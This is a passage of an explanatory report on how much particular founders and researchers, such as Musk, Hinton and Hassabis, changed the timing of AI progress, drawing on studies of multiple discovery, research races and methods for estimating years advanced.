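# Counterfactual impact of particular founders and researchers on the course of AI

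## The question, the people and the dates

Histories of artificial intelligence (AI) tend to credit each change of direction to a few people. Geoffrey Hinton and two students revived neural networks, Demis Hassabis and two partners founded the laboratory DeepMind, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI with a group of researchers and engineers. The counterfactual impact of these people depends on how much of this would have happened without them, and how much later.

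People close to the founding of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, have made different claims about what it depended on. In April 2026 Musk told a court in Oakland, California, that OpenAI would not exist without him, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Dustin Moskovitz, a funder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, puts the chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without Open Philanthropy's grant at "effectively 0%". These claims could both be true because they concern different scenarios. Musk was describing a history without him, and so without his money, name and recruiting, while Moskovitz was describing one with every founder in place and only the grant missing. The trial did not settle Musk's claim. It concerned whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit structure, and the jury did not decide even that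 because it found that Musk had sued too late, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

### Impact, replaceability and years advanced

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had a named person not acted. The researcher Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes it as a subtraction:

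Impact of a person = value of the world − value of the world without that person

A person's counterfactual impact can be measured in lives, money or, in the history of a technology, dates. It is often smaller than their visible work suggests. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives a standard example in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). A surgeon performs a hundred life-saving operations, but if the surgeon had chosen another career, someone else would probably have taken the job and saved many of the same patients.

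Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing soon afterwards. The group 80,000 Hours had become less confident by 2015 that someone else would do a job if a good candidate turned it down, because skilled jobs often stay empty in that situation. This doubt applies more strongly to founders, because nobody advertises for a person to start a new laboratory the way a hospital advertises when a surgeon leaves.

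Counterfactual impact can also be negative. In 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, a bystander pushes the paramedics aside and revives an injured person but damages their spine, which the paramedics would not have done. A founder who takes up money and staff that a more careful founder would have used is in much the same position.

"Years advanced" is how many years later an event would have occurred without the person. OpenAI opened in December 2015. If a similar laboratory would have opened in December 2017 without a certain founder, that founder advanced the event by two years. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord models an "advancement" as a shift of the curve of progress to an earlier date, with its shape unchanged. Ord points out that if an event is bound to happen eventually, whoever causes it now only brings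 it forward. Farming is his clearest example, since people invented it independently in at least five parts of the world. The case for the inevitability of the phonetic alphabet is much weaker because it arose only once.

The date a technology arrives reflects its speed but not its character, meaning the form it takes, who controls it and with what precautions. A person might hardly change the date and still decide whether a nonprofit or an advertising company gets there first. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* describes the same contrast as "changing where we are going, rather than just how soon we get there". It also argues that advancing progress may be good or bad, depending on whether doing so also brings the end of humanity closer. An estimate of how many years someone advanced AI therefore doesn't show whether their influence was good or bad.

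### Choosing what to remove

Much of the disagreement about founders comes from not specifying how a founder is imagined to be removed from history. *Everything You Need to Know About Historical Counterfactuals* (2023), a post on Futures of Science, a blog at the University of Turku, illustrates the problem with the astronomer Arthur Eddington, whose eclipse measurements of 1919 made Einstein famous. Eddington was a Quaker who hoped to mend relations between British and German science after the First World War. Whether anyone would have made the measurements in 1919 had he not been a Quaker depends greatly on whether one imagines an Eddington with some other religious belief or one who had lost his faith in humanity. The blog's remedy, taken from the philosopher James Woodward, is to make a "surgical" change by stating exactly what is different, altering nothing else directly, and then working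 out the consequences from general principles that others can inspect.

A counterfactual about the history of AI has to specify how many people are removed. If only Musk is removed from the founding of OpenAI, ten of the eleven co-founders nominally remain. But Musk personally recruited one of them, the researcher Ilya Sutskever, from Google, according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga*, so Sutskever may be lost too unless someone else recruits him. If all eleven are removed, the question becomes whether another group would have built something similar. A still larger removal would take away a whole circle of investors and researchers who believed that powerful AI was coming. Larger removals tend to have larger impacts because they also take away the likeliest substitutes, so a circle can be indispensable even if no single member is.

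The date of the removal also matters. The philosopher David Lewis held that one should normally keep the past as it was until just before the change, a rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out in detail. Under this rule, removing Musk in late 2015 leaves in place his earlier $5 million investment in DeepMind and his attempt to stop Google from buying the company, while removing him in 2010 eliminates both.

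A person's counterfactual impact also depends on whether someone else would have filled their role. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*. If we assume that no one would have replaced that money, his absence looks fatal or nearly fatal to OpenAI. If we allow for other donors, his absence could have delayed the laboratory by some months and deprived it of a famous name. An estimate of replaceability has to leave the role open, because its purpose is to find out who would have filled it. But it should not assume that a substitute is always available, an assumption that Futures of Science criticises. Anyone who claims that another donor would have appeared should be able to name one who had the money and the motive at the time.

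Even a careful answer will usually be a probability. Lewis allowed for this in his later account, in which one event depends on another if the first would have been much less likely without the second. Someone who raised the chance that a laboratory would be founded from one in ten to nine in ten had a large impact, even though it might have been founded anyway.

### Overdetermined events and shared credit

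An event is overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause, so removing any single cause would not have prevented it. If several assassins fatally shoot a dictator at the same moment, he would have died even if any one of them had not fired. In preemption, by contrast, one assassin fires and a second, seeing the trigger pulled, holds back. Lewis wanted to say that the first assassin caused the death even though the dictator would have died anyway. He argued this by tracing a chain of dependence. The bullet's flight depends on the first assassin, and once the bullet is in flight and the second assassin has held back, the death depends on the bullet.

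Preemption is probably the more useful model for technology. Suppose two groups plan similar laboratories, and the second gives up when it hears that the first has found funding. The first group's founders caused the laboratory that exists, but their counterfactual impact is only the difference between that laboratory and the one the second group would have built, including any delay. People can cause something without making a large difference to the outcome, and much of the argument about founders confuses the two.

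Counterfactual impact also gives odd results in the opposite case, where an event needs everybody. If a laboratory worth 100 units needs two founders, one with money and one with the trust of good researchers, then each has a counterfactual impact of 100, and the two impacts add up to 200. In Sempere's version, two donors each put $1,000 into a $2,000 project worth 15 units, and each can truthfully claim all 15. Several people can each be right that something would not exist without them, but their impacts cannot meaningfully be added together.

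The revival of neural networks is a plausible case of individuals changing the course of AI. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* credits it to three people who worked largely apart: Hinton, who persisted with the method; Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia made the chips; and Fei-Fei Li, who assembled the training images. If the boom needed all three people, the counterfactual impact of each is the whole boom.

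When either of two people would have sufficed, their individual impacts instead add up to less than the total. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at roughly the same time. Either would have invented it without the other, so on Sempere's simple reckoning each had an impact of zero. (Counting years advanced would add back any delay that losing one of them would have caused.) Sempere prefers to divide credit with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each person adds on arriving, over every possible order of arrival. In the example of the two founders, whoever comes first adds nothing and whoever comes second adds 100, so each gets an average of 50 and the shares add up to the full 100.

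Now suppose instead that either founder could have built the laboratory alone. The first to arrive adds 100, the second adds nothing, and the average is again 50 each. Because the Shapley value gives the same shares to two indispensable people as to two redundant ones, it is the wrong tool for finding out whether an event would have come later without a particular person. It may still be a fair way to divide credit, and Sempere argues that it also leads donors to better joint decisions.

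Overdetermined harms raise a moral version of the problem. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and give it away, where the first release does all the damage. Each can say that the other nine would have done it regardless. The philosopher Derek Parfit once held that in such cases people must consider the effects of what they do together, but he withdrew the view in *What We Together Do* (1988), writing that we never need to appeal to those effects. According to Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, Parfit's earlier view rested mainly on intuitions about overdetermined harms. The factual question is easier than the moral one, because one can report separately what follows from removing one of the ten and what follows from removing all of them.

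### The technology in brief

A neural network is a large set of simple mathematical functions called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers, weights some more heavily than others, and passes on a result. The adjustable weights are the network's parameters. Deep learning uses networks with many layers of neurons.

Training sets the weights, which start out random. The computer runs the network on an example, compares the output with the right answer, and nudges each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over thousands or trillions of examples.

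Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips that Nvidia first made for video games. They contain many small processors that work at the same time, and the work of training a neural network is easy to split among them. In 2012, Hinton's group used two GPUs to train a network hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor could have.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from what came before. Large ones can answer questions, translate and write computer programs. Scaling means improving them mainly by using more computation, data and parameters. The idea has roots in image recognition. The researcher Yann LeCun described a network with 60,000 parameters in 1998, and the winning network of 2012, similar in design, had 60 million.

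An AGI lab is an organisation that says it aims to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The main examples in this report are DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Dates, 2006 to 2026

Most of these entries follow Understanding AI and the timeline in R&D World, a trade publication. They name the people who usually get the credit, which is not evidence that each event depended on them.

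- **2006:** Nvidia, under Jensen Huang, announces CUDA, software that opens its GPUs to uses other than graphics.
- **2009:** Fei-Fei Li, Jia Deng and colleagues publish ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures.
- **September 2010:** Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London.
- **2012:** Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton win the ImageNet contest with AlexNet, a deep neural network.
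- **January 2014:** Google, under Larry Page, buys DeepMind for about $500 million.
- **December 2015:** Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Sutskever and seven others launch OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- **March 2016:** AlphaGo, by David Silver, Hassabis and colleagues at DeepMind, beats the Go champion Lee Sedol.
- **June 2017:** Ashish Vaswani and seven co-authors at Google publish the transformer, the network design behind later language models.
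- **February 2018:** Musk leaves OpenAI's board.
- **June 2018:** Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI release GPT-1, the first of its GPT language models.
- **2019:** OpenAI announces GPT-2, which Dario Amodei helped to lead, and at first holds back the full version.
- **January 2020:** Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI publish scaling laws for language models.
- **2020:** Amodei's team at OpenAI produces GPT-3, a far larger model.
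- **2021:** Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and five other former OpenAI staff found Anthropic.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI, under Altman, releases ChatGPT; John Schulman gets much of the credit for its training.
- **March 2023:** Musk incorporates xAI, a rival to OpenAI.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, dismisses Altman, who returns within days.
- **May 2026:** A jury rejects Musk's suit against OpenAI and Altman.

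## How often someone else would have made the same discovery

The people in the list of dates get the credit because they came first, whether several rivals were a month behind or nobody else was trying. Sociologists and economists have spent about a century studying how often someone else would have made the same discovery, across the sciences. Most of their evidence concerns multiple discovery, in which two or more people or teams independently make the same finding.

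### Lists of multiple discoveries

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 multiple discoveries. It included calculus, oxygen and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent applications almost simultaneously. The sociologist Robert Merton later collected 264 cases, and Simonton, after a decade of searching by hand, collected 1,434. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton's 1961 conclusion that all discoveries are "in principle, potential multiples", and that the ones that need a special explanation are those made only once. In the popular form of the argument, given in the magazine The Psychologist, the electric lamp would have arrived even if one of its inventors had never been born, because Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented lamps in 1879.

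A list of multiple discoveries cannot give a rate, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. Matt Clancy argues in his research review, *How common is independent discovery?*, that such lists show only that multiple discovery is possible. If the histories that Ogburn and Thomas searched contained 300 discoveries, half were multiples, but only one in a thousand was if they contained 150,000. Lists can also understate how often someone else would have made a discovery, because nobody has a reason to make it again once it is widely known. Several people may have been a year away from a discovery credited to one person.

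The lists also mix short delays with very long ones. Ogburn and Thomas included the nebular hypothesis, the idea that the solar system condensed out of a cloud. Immanuel Kant proposed it in 1755 and Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1796. The runner-up lag, the time between the first team's result and the next team's comparable one, was 41 years. The case suggests that someone else would have had the idea eventually, but not necessarily soon.

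Merton himself became more careful in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), where he wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. Historians usually don't know how many people worked on a problem and failed to solve it. Merton argued that if funders cut the number of people working on a problem, its solution may stop being inevitable, at least for some time. He also pointed out that scientists sometimes ignore a published discovery until somebody makes it again, so a second discoverer can matter too.

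Merton's account of genius applies to anyone credited with several advances. He thought that other scientists would eventually have made all of a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken many of them to do it. On this view, losing one exceptional researcher causes many separate delays, none of them permanent. Merton's evidence was that great scientists took part in a great many multiples, which are discoveries that two or more people made independently. This is much weaker evidence about the discoveries they made alone than about the ones they shared.

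### Measured rates

Estimating a rate requires a large set of projects that nobody selected for having rivals. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom's *Competition in Science* (1974) reports his spring 1966 survey of 1,947 American academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Some 63% said that another scientist had beaten them to a discovery at least once in their careers, and 1.2% said that this had already happened to their current project. Clancy assumes that people were on average halfway through their projects, so he doubles the second figure to about 2.5% per project. That rate is consistent with the career figure, because a scientist who runs 40 projects, each with a 2.5% chance of losing to a rival, has a 64% chance of losing at least one. Both survey figures rely on the scientists' own judgement that the rival had found the same thing.

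The best data come from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Before publishing a structure, they must deposit it in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it secret until publication, usually for two to six months. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) looked for cases where two or more teams deposited the same structure before any of them could have seen a rival's. An earlier version of their study, which Clancy uses, found more than one independent discoverer for 2.9% of proteins. In the 2025 version, they count 1,611 races involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%, and estimate that a finished project has about a 3% chance of losing such a race.

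The 3% figure is the chance that a rival was only months behind. It excludes a team that was a year behind, even though that team would have been an excellent substitute if the winners had never existed. The share of protein structures that someone else would have found within, say, three years must therefore be higher than 3%, and perhaps much higher. On the other hand, a protein has one correct shape, so two teams can easily reach the same result, whereas two teams designing software could both succeed and produce quite different things.

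Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists to guess their chance of losing a race between submission and publication. The average guess was 27%, about nine times the true figure. So a researcher's recollection that rivals were close behind is weak evidence unless someone can name the rivals and show what they had done by then.

Patents give a much lower rate. Until 2013, American law awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else filed first, so the patent office held a proceeding called an interference when two parties claimed the same invention. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares them with 6.3 million successful applications from about the same period, which gives a rate of 0.02%. That is more than a hundred times lower than the rate for proteins, but an interference requires two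 parties to file at about the same time and pursue the dispute to a decision, whereas the protein archive records almost every team that finishes. Clancy also used rejected applications to estimate how often inventors repeat an older patented invention, and got a figure of up to 8% over a decade. He puts little weight on it, because some of those inventors may have copied the patent and other inventors may have given up after finding it.

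A study of evolutionary medicine by Painter and colleagues gives a figure closer to the one for proteins. Between 2007 and 2011, 3,488 new technical terms entered that literature and stayed in use, and in 197 cases (5.6%) more than one paper introduced the term in the same year. Some of those pairs came from a single author, so Clancy thinks the true rate is closer to 2% to 3%. He concludes that for most papers or patents, nobody else would have reproduced the work within two decades if the original had never existed.

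### Important problems have more rivals

That conclusion is about the average paper, so it may not apply to the papers that changed AI. Hill and Stein argue in *Race to the Bottom* that the projects with the most scientific potential attract the most competitors. They predicted how often other papers would cite each protein's structure, using only what scientists knew before starting work, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. More teams worked on the proteins with higher predicted citations, and the most popular group of similar proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Hagstrom had similarly found in 1966 that scientists with many citations were more likely to have lost a discovery to someone else, even after he allowed for how much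 they published.

Competition also affects the speed and quality of research. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), teams in the most competitive protein races deposited their structures two months sooner than teams working on less sought-after proteins, and their work was significantly worse. Losing a rival can therefore slow the remaining teams a little and make them more careful.

Clancy compares scientific knowledge to a tree with a robust trunk but branches and twigs that could have grown in other places. If everyone can see that a discovery would be valuable, many people look for it and one of them will probably succeed. The details are less likely to be found by someone else, because only one group may ever work on them. The distinction is persuasive, but Clancy has no measured rate for important discoveries. The 10% chance per year that someone else succeeds is an assumption he uses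 as an illustration.

The discoveries least likely to be made by someone else are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Few people look for them, so if one researcher gives up, another may not try for a very long time. Nautilus' *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* adds that established scientists tend to make predictable discoveries because they are stuck in their usual questions and methods, and they leave the unexpected ones to outsiders. The argument rests on examples rather than measurements, but it fits the protein data, in which teams concentrated on whatever already looked promising.

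For AI, this makes it important to know when other researchers could see that a line of work was promising. A neural network result from 2008 may have mattered as much as one from 2018, but far more people were ready to produce the later one.

### A citation test of inevitability

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to test Merton's claim on a much larger scale. They used the disruption index, a score based on what later papers cite:

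Disruption index = (later papers citing only the new paper − later papers citing both it and its references) ÷ (both of those groups + later papers citing only its references)

Suppose 100 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both it and the older work it relied on, and 80 cite only the older work. The score is (100 − 20) ÷ 200, or 0.4. A high score means later researchers mostly cite the new paper without citing its sources. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the paper has displaced its most-cited reference, much as light bulbs displaced candles. If several papers displace the same reference, they count as multiple discoveries.

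Li and colleagues started with more than 40 million journal articles, selected 12,564 from 1900 to 2020 that had at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and grouped those that shared a most-cited reference. Merton's model assumed that independent discoverers appear at random, so the number per discovery would follow a Poisson distribution and large groups would be extremely rare. The team instead found a long tail, with a few references displaced by far more papers than this model predicts. The distributions in Merton's and Simonton's lists and in the protein data had the same shape. The team concluded that breakthroughs come in multiples and are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions.

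The long tail is good evidence that researchers crowd around some problems, as they do around some proteins. But it does not show that most breakthroughs had a second discoverer, because the graph of the distribution, like the older lists, leaves out the discoveries that had none. It includes only 624 multiple breakthroughs, which a language model picked out.

A more basic problem is that papers that displace the same reference may not contain the same discovery. Li and colleagues' main evidence that they do is that a high-scoring paper and its most-cited reference share a field label 62% of the time, against 1.5% for two papers chosen at random. But the labels are as broad as "Molecular Biology", and most papers cite work from their own field, so a fairer comparison would be with ordinary papers and their most-cited references. Even if the labels always matched, this would only show that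 the two papers concerned the same subject.

Li and colleagues' examples of multiple discovery vary in how independent and how similar the discoveries were. Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 independently proved that no general procedure can decide whether any given mathematical statement is provable. But Church used an abstract notation for functions and Turing an imaginary machine, and computer science might have developed differently with only Church's version. Li and colleagues also pair James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA with one by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, but these were not independent, because Watson and Crick had used Franklin's X-ray data.

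Another example shows that the index can pick out papers that don't share a discovery. Meteorologist Edward Lorenz's 1963 paper, a founding work of chaos theory, displaced Lord Rayleigh's 1916 paper on convection in a heated fluid. An improved theory of convection might have displaced Rayleigh's paper too, without revealing anything about chaos. The 47-year gap also shows that a displacing paper can appear at almost any time, and a later one may well be written by people who had read an earlier one.

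The index can also miss real multiples. On 11 November 1974 two teams announced the same new subatomic particle in papers that cited each other, and R&D World reports that this distorted their scores. Later work that cited one paper would often also cite the other, which was among the first paper's references. According to the University of Virginia's *A New Measure of Scientific Disruption*, the index can rank one of two such papers at the top and the other at the bottom, or put both at the bottom. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn have designed an alternative measure to deal with this problem.

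The study is even less informative about AI because it excludes conference papers, which include much of the field's most important work. Li and colleagues did score the 2017 transformer paper, which scientists in their survey had nominated as a breakthrough, but it received 0.03, well below their cut-off of 0.2.

### What happens when scientists are cut off or die

The First World War separated groups of scientists much as an experimenter would. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and international conferences largely stopped. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), whose study Clancy describes, found that the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85%. They also compared paper titles. Before 1914, a paper from one side was about as similar to its closest matches from the other side as to its closest matches from its own. Similarity to the other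 side's papers then declined every year until the war ended and did not fully recover.

The two sides' work grew less similar, which suggests that discoveries were not simply waiting for the next competent person. However, war also gave governments reasons to redirect research, and similar titles are only a rough sign of similar findings. Deep learning developed under nearly the opposite conditions. Researchers in different countries could read one another's papers within days, so they tended to see the same next step at the same time. This makes it more likely that someone else was close to any discovery that followed from published work.

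Fast publication also makes rivals harder to count. When the American patent office began publishing applications after 18 months instead of waiting for a decision, later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5% to 15%, according to Lück and colleagues, cited by Clancy. Some inventors evidently gave up or changed direction after seeing that someone else had got there first. In AI, the second team has usually read the first team's paper, so it is an informed follower, meaning a team that succeeds after learning that an approach works. The delay between the two teams' results therefore understates how long the field would have waited without the first team.

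The Cold War separated Soviet and American mathematicians for much longer. Borjas and Doran (2012), also in Clancy's account, write that Andrei Kolmogorov built a school at Moscow State University that attracted Vladimir Arnold and other gifted students over four decades. American mathematicians did far less work in the school's subfields than expected for the size of their profession, which Borjas and Doran attribute to the lack of a pair comparable to Kolmogorov and Arnold. After the Soviet Union opened up, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem he had failed to solve for 20 years to a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems.

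This is some of the best evidence that a large and talented community can leave an area underdeveloped for decades. Even so, the arrival of Soviet ideas did not dramatically change the total output of mathematics or how often people cited it. The most important results may already have spread abroad, or Americans may have found them independently. Clancy suggests checking how many of the 100 most-cited Soviet papers that stayed unknown abroad had an American equivalent, which would do much to settle the question. For AI, the Kolmogorov case suggests paying attention to people who trained and brought together other researchers, because a school of researchers can be harder to replace than a single result.

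The economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues have studied the early deaths of leading scientists, which come closer to the removal of one named person. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010) they followed the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and stayed lower. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) examined the fields of 452 such scientists. Former collaborators published less in the field after the death, while people who had never worked with the dead scientist published more. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

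These scientists had already made the discoveries they were famous for, so the studies measure the loss of a leader and of that leader's future work. They cannot show what would have happened if the person had never entered the field. After the loss, other people enter the field and often take it in a different direction. This effect may be weaker in a young field, which has fewer established figures to deter newcomers. A crowded field would also have more people ready to take over, though they would not necessarily continue the same programme.

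## How to estimate the years a person advanced a technology

Studies of multiple discovery give averages over thousands of projects, but a claim that a founder made AI arrive earlier concerns a single event. Testing that claim requires an estimate of how many years earlier. The estimate can come from the chance per year that someone else succeeds, the time the next team took, the trend in computing power and cost, or the judgement of informed people. These methods can be wrong for different reasons, so an estimate is more credible if two of them give similar answers.

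### The discovery rate

The discovery rate, r, is the chance per year that someone else makes a discovery not yet made. If it stays constant, two formulas follow:

Chance that nobody has succeeded after t years = exp(−rt)

Average delay = 1/r

exp(−rt) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power −rt. The median delay is 0.69/r, and the actual delay is equally likely to be longer or shorter than this. The average delay is longer than the median because a few extremely long waits raise it.

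If r is 2.5% a year, close to the share of academic projects that lose to a rival, there is a 61% chance that nobody has made the discovery after 20 years, and the average delay is 40 years. If r is 10%, the chance falls to 14% and the average delay to ten years. Clancy similarly used rates of 2% to 3% and found a 54% to 67% chance that nobody would publish the idea within 20 years. But those rates are per project. If a project takes two years, the yearly rate is half as large, and the chance rises to between 74% and 82%.

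A constant rate suits a subject in which little changes. In AI, computing became cheaper every year, so more and more groups could afford a given experiment. If the rate doubles every year from a starting value r₀, the first formula becomes:

Chance that nobody has succeeded after t years = exp(−r₀ × (2^t − 1) ÷ 0.693)

The median delay is the time at which this chance reaches one half. For a starting rate of 5%, 2^t then equals 1 + 0.48 ÷ 0.05, or 10.6, so t is about 3.4 years. With a constant rate of 5%, the median would be about 14 years.

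| Discovery rate | Chance of no success after 5 years | Median delay | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, constant | 88% | 28 years | 40 years |
| 5%, constant | 78% | 14 years | 20 years |
| 10%, constant | 61% | 7 years | 10 years |
| 5%, doubling yearly | 11% | 3.4 years | 3.3 years |

When the rate doubles every year, its starting value matters much less. Starting at 2.5% instead of 5% adds only 11 months to the median delay, whereas halving a constant rate doubles the delay. Yearly doubling may be too fast, since *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run growth in computing power per dollar at about 1.5 times a year. If the discovery rate started at 5% and grew that fast, the median delay would be 4.7 years, still a third of the constant-rate figure.

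The hard part is estimating r for a particular event. One can list the teams that were working on the problem and add up their yearly chances of success. Five independent teams with a 4% chance each give a combined rate of 20% a year and an average delay of five years. But if three of those teams existed only because the person had inspired them, removing that person leaves a rate of 8% a year and an average delay of 12.5 years.

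The formula also doesn't account for what teams have already learned. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, criticises earlier economic models of research races because they use the exponential distribution, in which the chance of success doesn't depend on past work. Under this constant rate, a laboratory that has prepared for three years is no more likely to succeed next month than one that started yesterday. The formula therefore overstates the delay if a rival had nearly finished.

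The rate can also fall. *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) models firms that don't know how hard a problem is. As time passes without success, they grow more pessimistic, spend less and may give up. Neural networks before their revival are a likely example, since a method with a reputation for failure attracts few new teams.

Uncertainty about r also lengthens the expected delay. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be easy, with a rate of 25% a year, or hard, with a rate of 2.5%. The expected delay is 4 years in the first case and 40 in the second, for an average of 22. Averaging the two rates first would give 13.75% and a delay of only about seven years. This matters because discoveries differ so much in how many rivals they attract. Li and colleagues found a long tail in counts of multiple discoveries, as one would expect if no single rate fits them all.

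### The runner-up lag

The second method uses the date of a runner-up's discovery instead of an assumed rate. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea*, an essay on the study of progress, gives the example of oxygen, which Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered in 1772 and Joseph Priestley independently in 1774. Oxygen transformed chemistry, but Scheele advanced its discovery by only about two years. The essay contrasts him with Richard Montague, who transformed formal semantics by applying tools from logic to the meaning of sentences. According to the essay, nobody else would have done this for a long time. The method gives no answer for Montague because he had no runner-up whose work could be dated.

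The method requires a definition of a comparable result, the date of each result, and evidence of what the second team knew about the first result. The third requirement causes the most trouble in AI. Priestley didn't know of Scheele's discovery of oxygen, so the date of his own discovery is a fair estimate of when oxygen would have been discovered without Scheele. If the second team knew of the first result, its date is too early to use as an estimate.

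Protein structure prediction is a well-documented case. In late 2020, DeepMind presented AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at the conference for the CASP14 contest. It was far more accurate than any other entry. The following July, *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) introduced RoseTTAFold, whose accuracy approached but did not match AlphaFold2's. On a simple reading of the dates, DeepMind was about seven months ahead.

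That reading does not account for what the second team learned from the first. DeepMind had not yet published its method, but it had outlined five advances in a talk, including a mechanism for relating distant parts of a protein and a way to train the whole network at once. Baek and colleagues tried different combinations of these and then added an idea of their own, a third track that processes three-dimensional coordinates alongside the other information. Their group was also already strong, with the next best method at the contest. Without DeepMind, they would have had to find the five ideas themselves and would not have known that such accuracy was possible.

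Knowing that something is possible can speed up a rival even without technical details. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) models firms that don't know how difficult a project is. A competitor's progress reduces a firm's chance of winning, but it also suggests that the project is easier than the firm thought.

Suppose a follower hears of a result, starts work at once and finishes in one year. Had it not heard, it would have started two years later and taken 18 months because of more false starts. The true delay is therefore three and a half years, which the runner-up lag of one year understates by two and a half.

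The opposite bias arises when a rival drops a problem after losing. Historians then see either no runner-up or a late one, although the rival might have finished soon if the first team had never existed. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* shows that this can happen even when the leader is only slightly ahead. If the follower cannot overtake and the winner takes the patent, continuing wastes money. The result changes if the follower can leap ahead at a later stage, or if rivals learn of each other's progress late. In Doraszelski's model, the firm that is behind sometimes works harder to catch up.

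Evidence from structural biology suggests that teams close to finishing rarely abandon their work. Kellogg Insight reported that papers which lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to appear. But these teams had already completed most of the research. A laboratory still deciding whether to begin an expensive project could change direction much more easily, and would leave little trace in the records.

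The choice of dates can also change the answer by months. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* counts seven months from GPT-3's publication to the completion of a better model at DeepMind. It also estimates that OpenAI delayed its paper by four months and DeepMind by nine, so the lag between the finished models differs from the lag between the papers. Completion dates are usually better for estimating what each lab could do at a given time, and publication dates for estimating when others learned of it.

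The most useful evidence about a runner-up is what it had done before hearing of the first result, as shown by its internal plans, computer purchases and half-finished models.

### Extrapolating computing power and cost

A third method asks when other people would have reached the necessary scale. It compares the computing power that a project used with the amount one would have expected at the time:

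Years ahead of trend = log(amount used ÷ amount expected) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with ten times the expected computing power. *From AGI to ASI* gives a growth rate of about four times a year for the largest training runs over the past decade. At that rate, the laboratory is 1.7 years ahead. But most of the growth came from bigger budgets. If other laboratories' budgets had stayed the same, they would have needed 5.7 years to match that model's computing power, assuming the amount they could buy per dollar grew 1.5 times a year as computing became cheaper.

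The answer therefore depends on whether anyone else would have decided to spend more, which is often what is in dispute. If OpenAI's spending encouraged its rivals to spend, a trend line that includes those rivals already reflects some of OpenAI's influence. A fairer trend line uses only models from before the event and excludes the laboratory under study. Even then, individual models scatter widely around the line, so a model far above it may be only slightly larger than what a rival was already planning.

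A cost trend also shows only when people could afford to build a technology, not whether they thought it was worth building. According to Rethink Priorities, Google and DeepMind had the computing power, data and engineers for a model like GPT-3, but didn't realize how useful it would be. When rivals don't see a technology's value, extrapolating costs gives the earliest date they could have built it, but they might have built it much later.

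### How much progress came from algorithms

AI progress depends on computing power and also on better algorithms, which let a model reach the same performance with less computation. If better algorithms produced most of the progress, the researchers who found them may matter more than the people who paid for larger computers.

In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of published language models that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated which inventions had produced this gain. They removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements individually reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including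 the transformer itself, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

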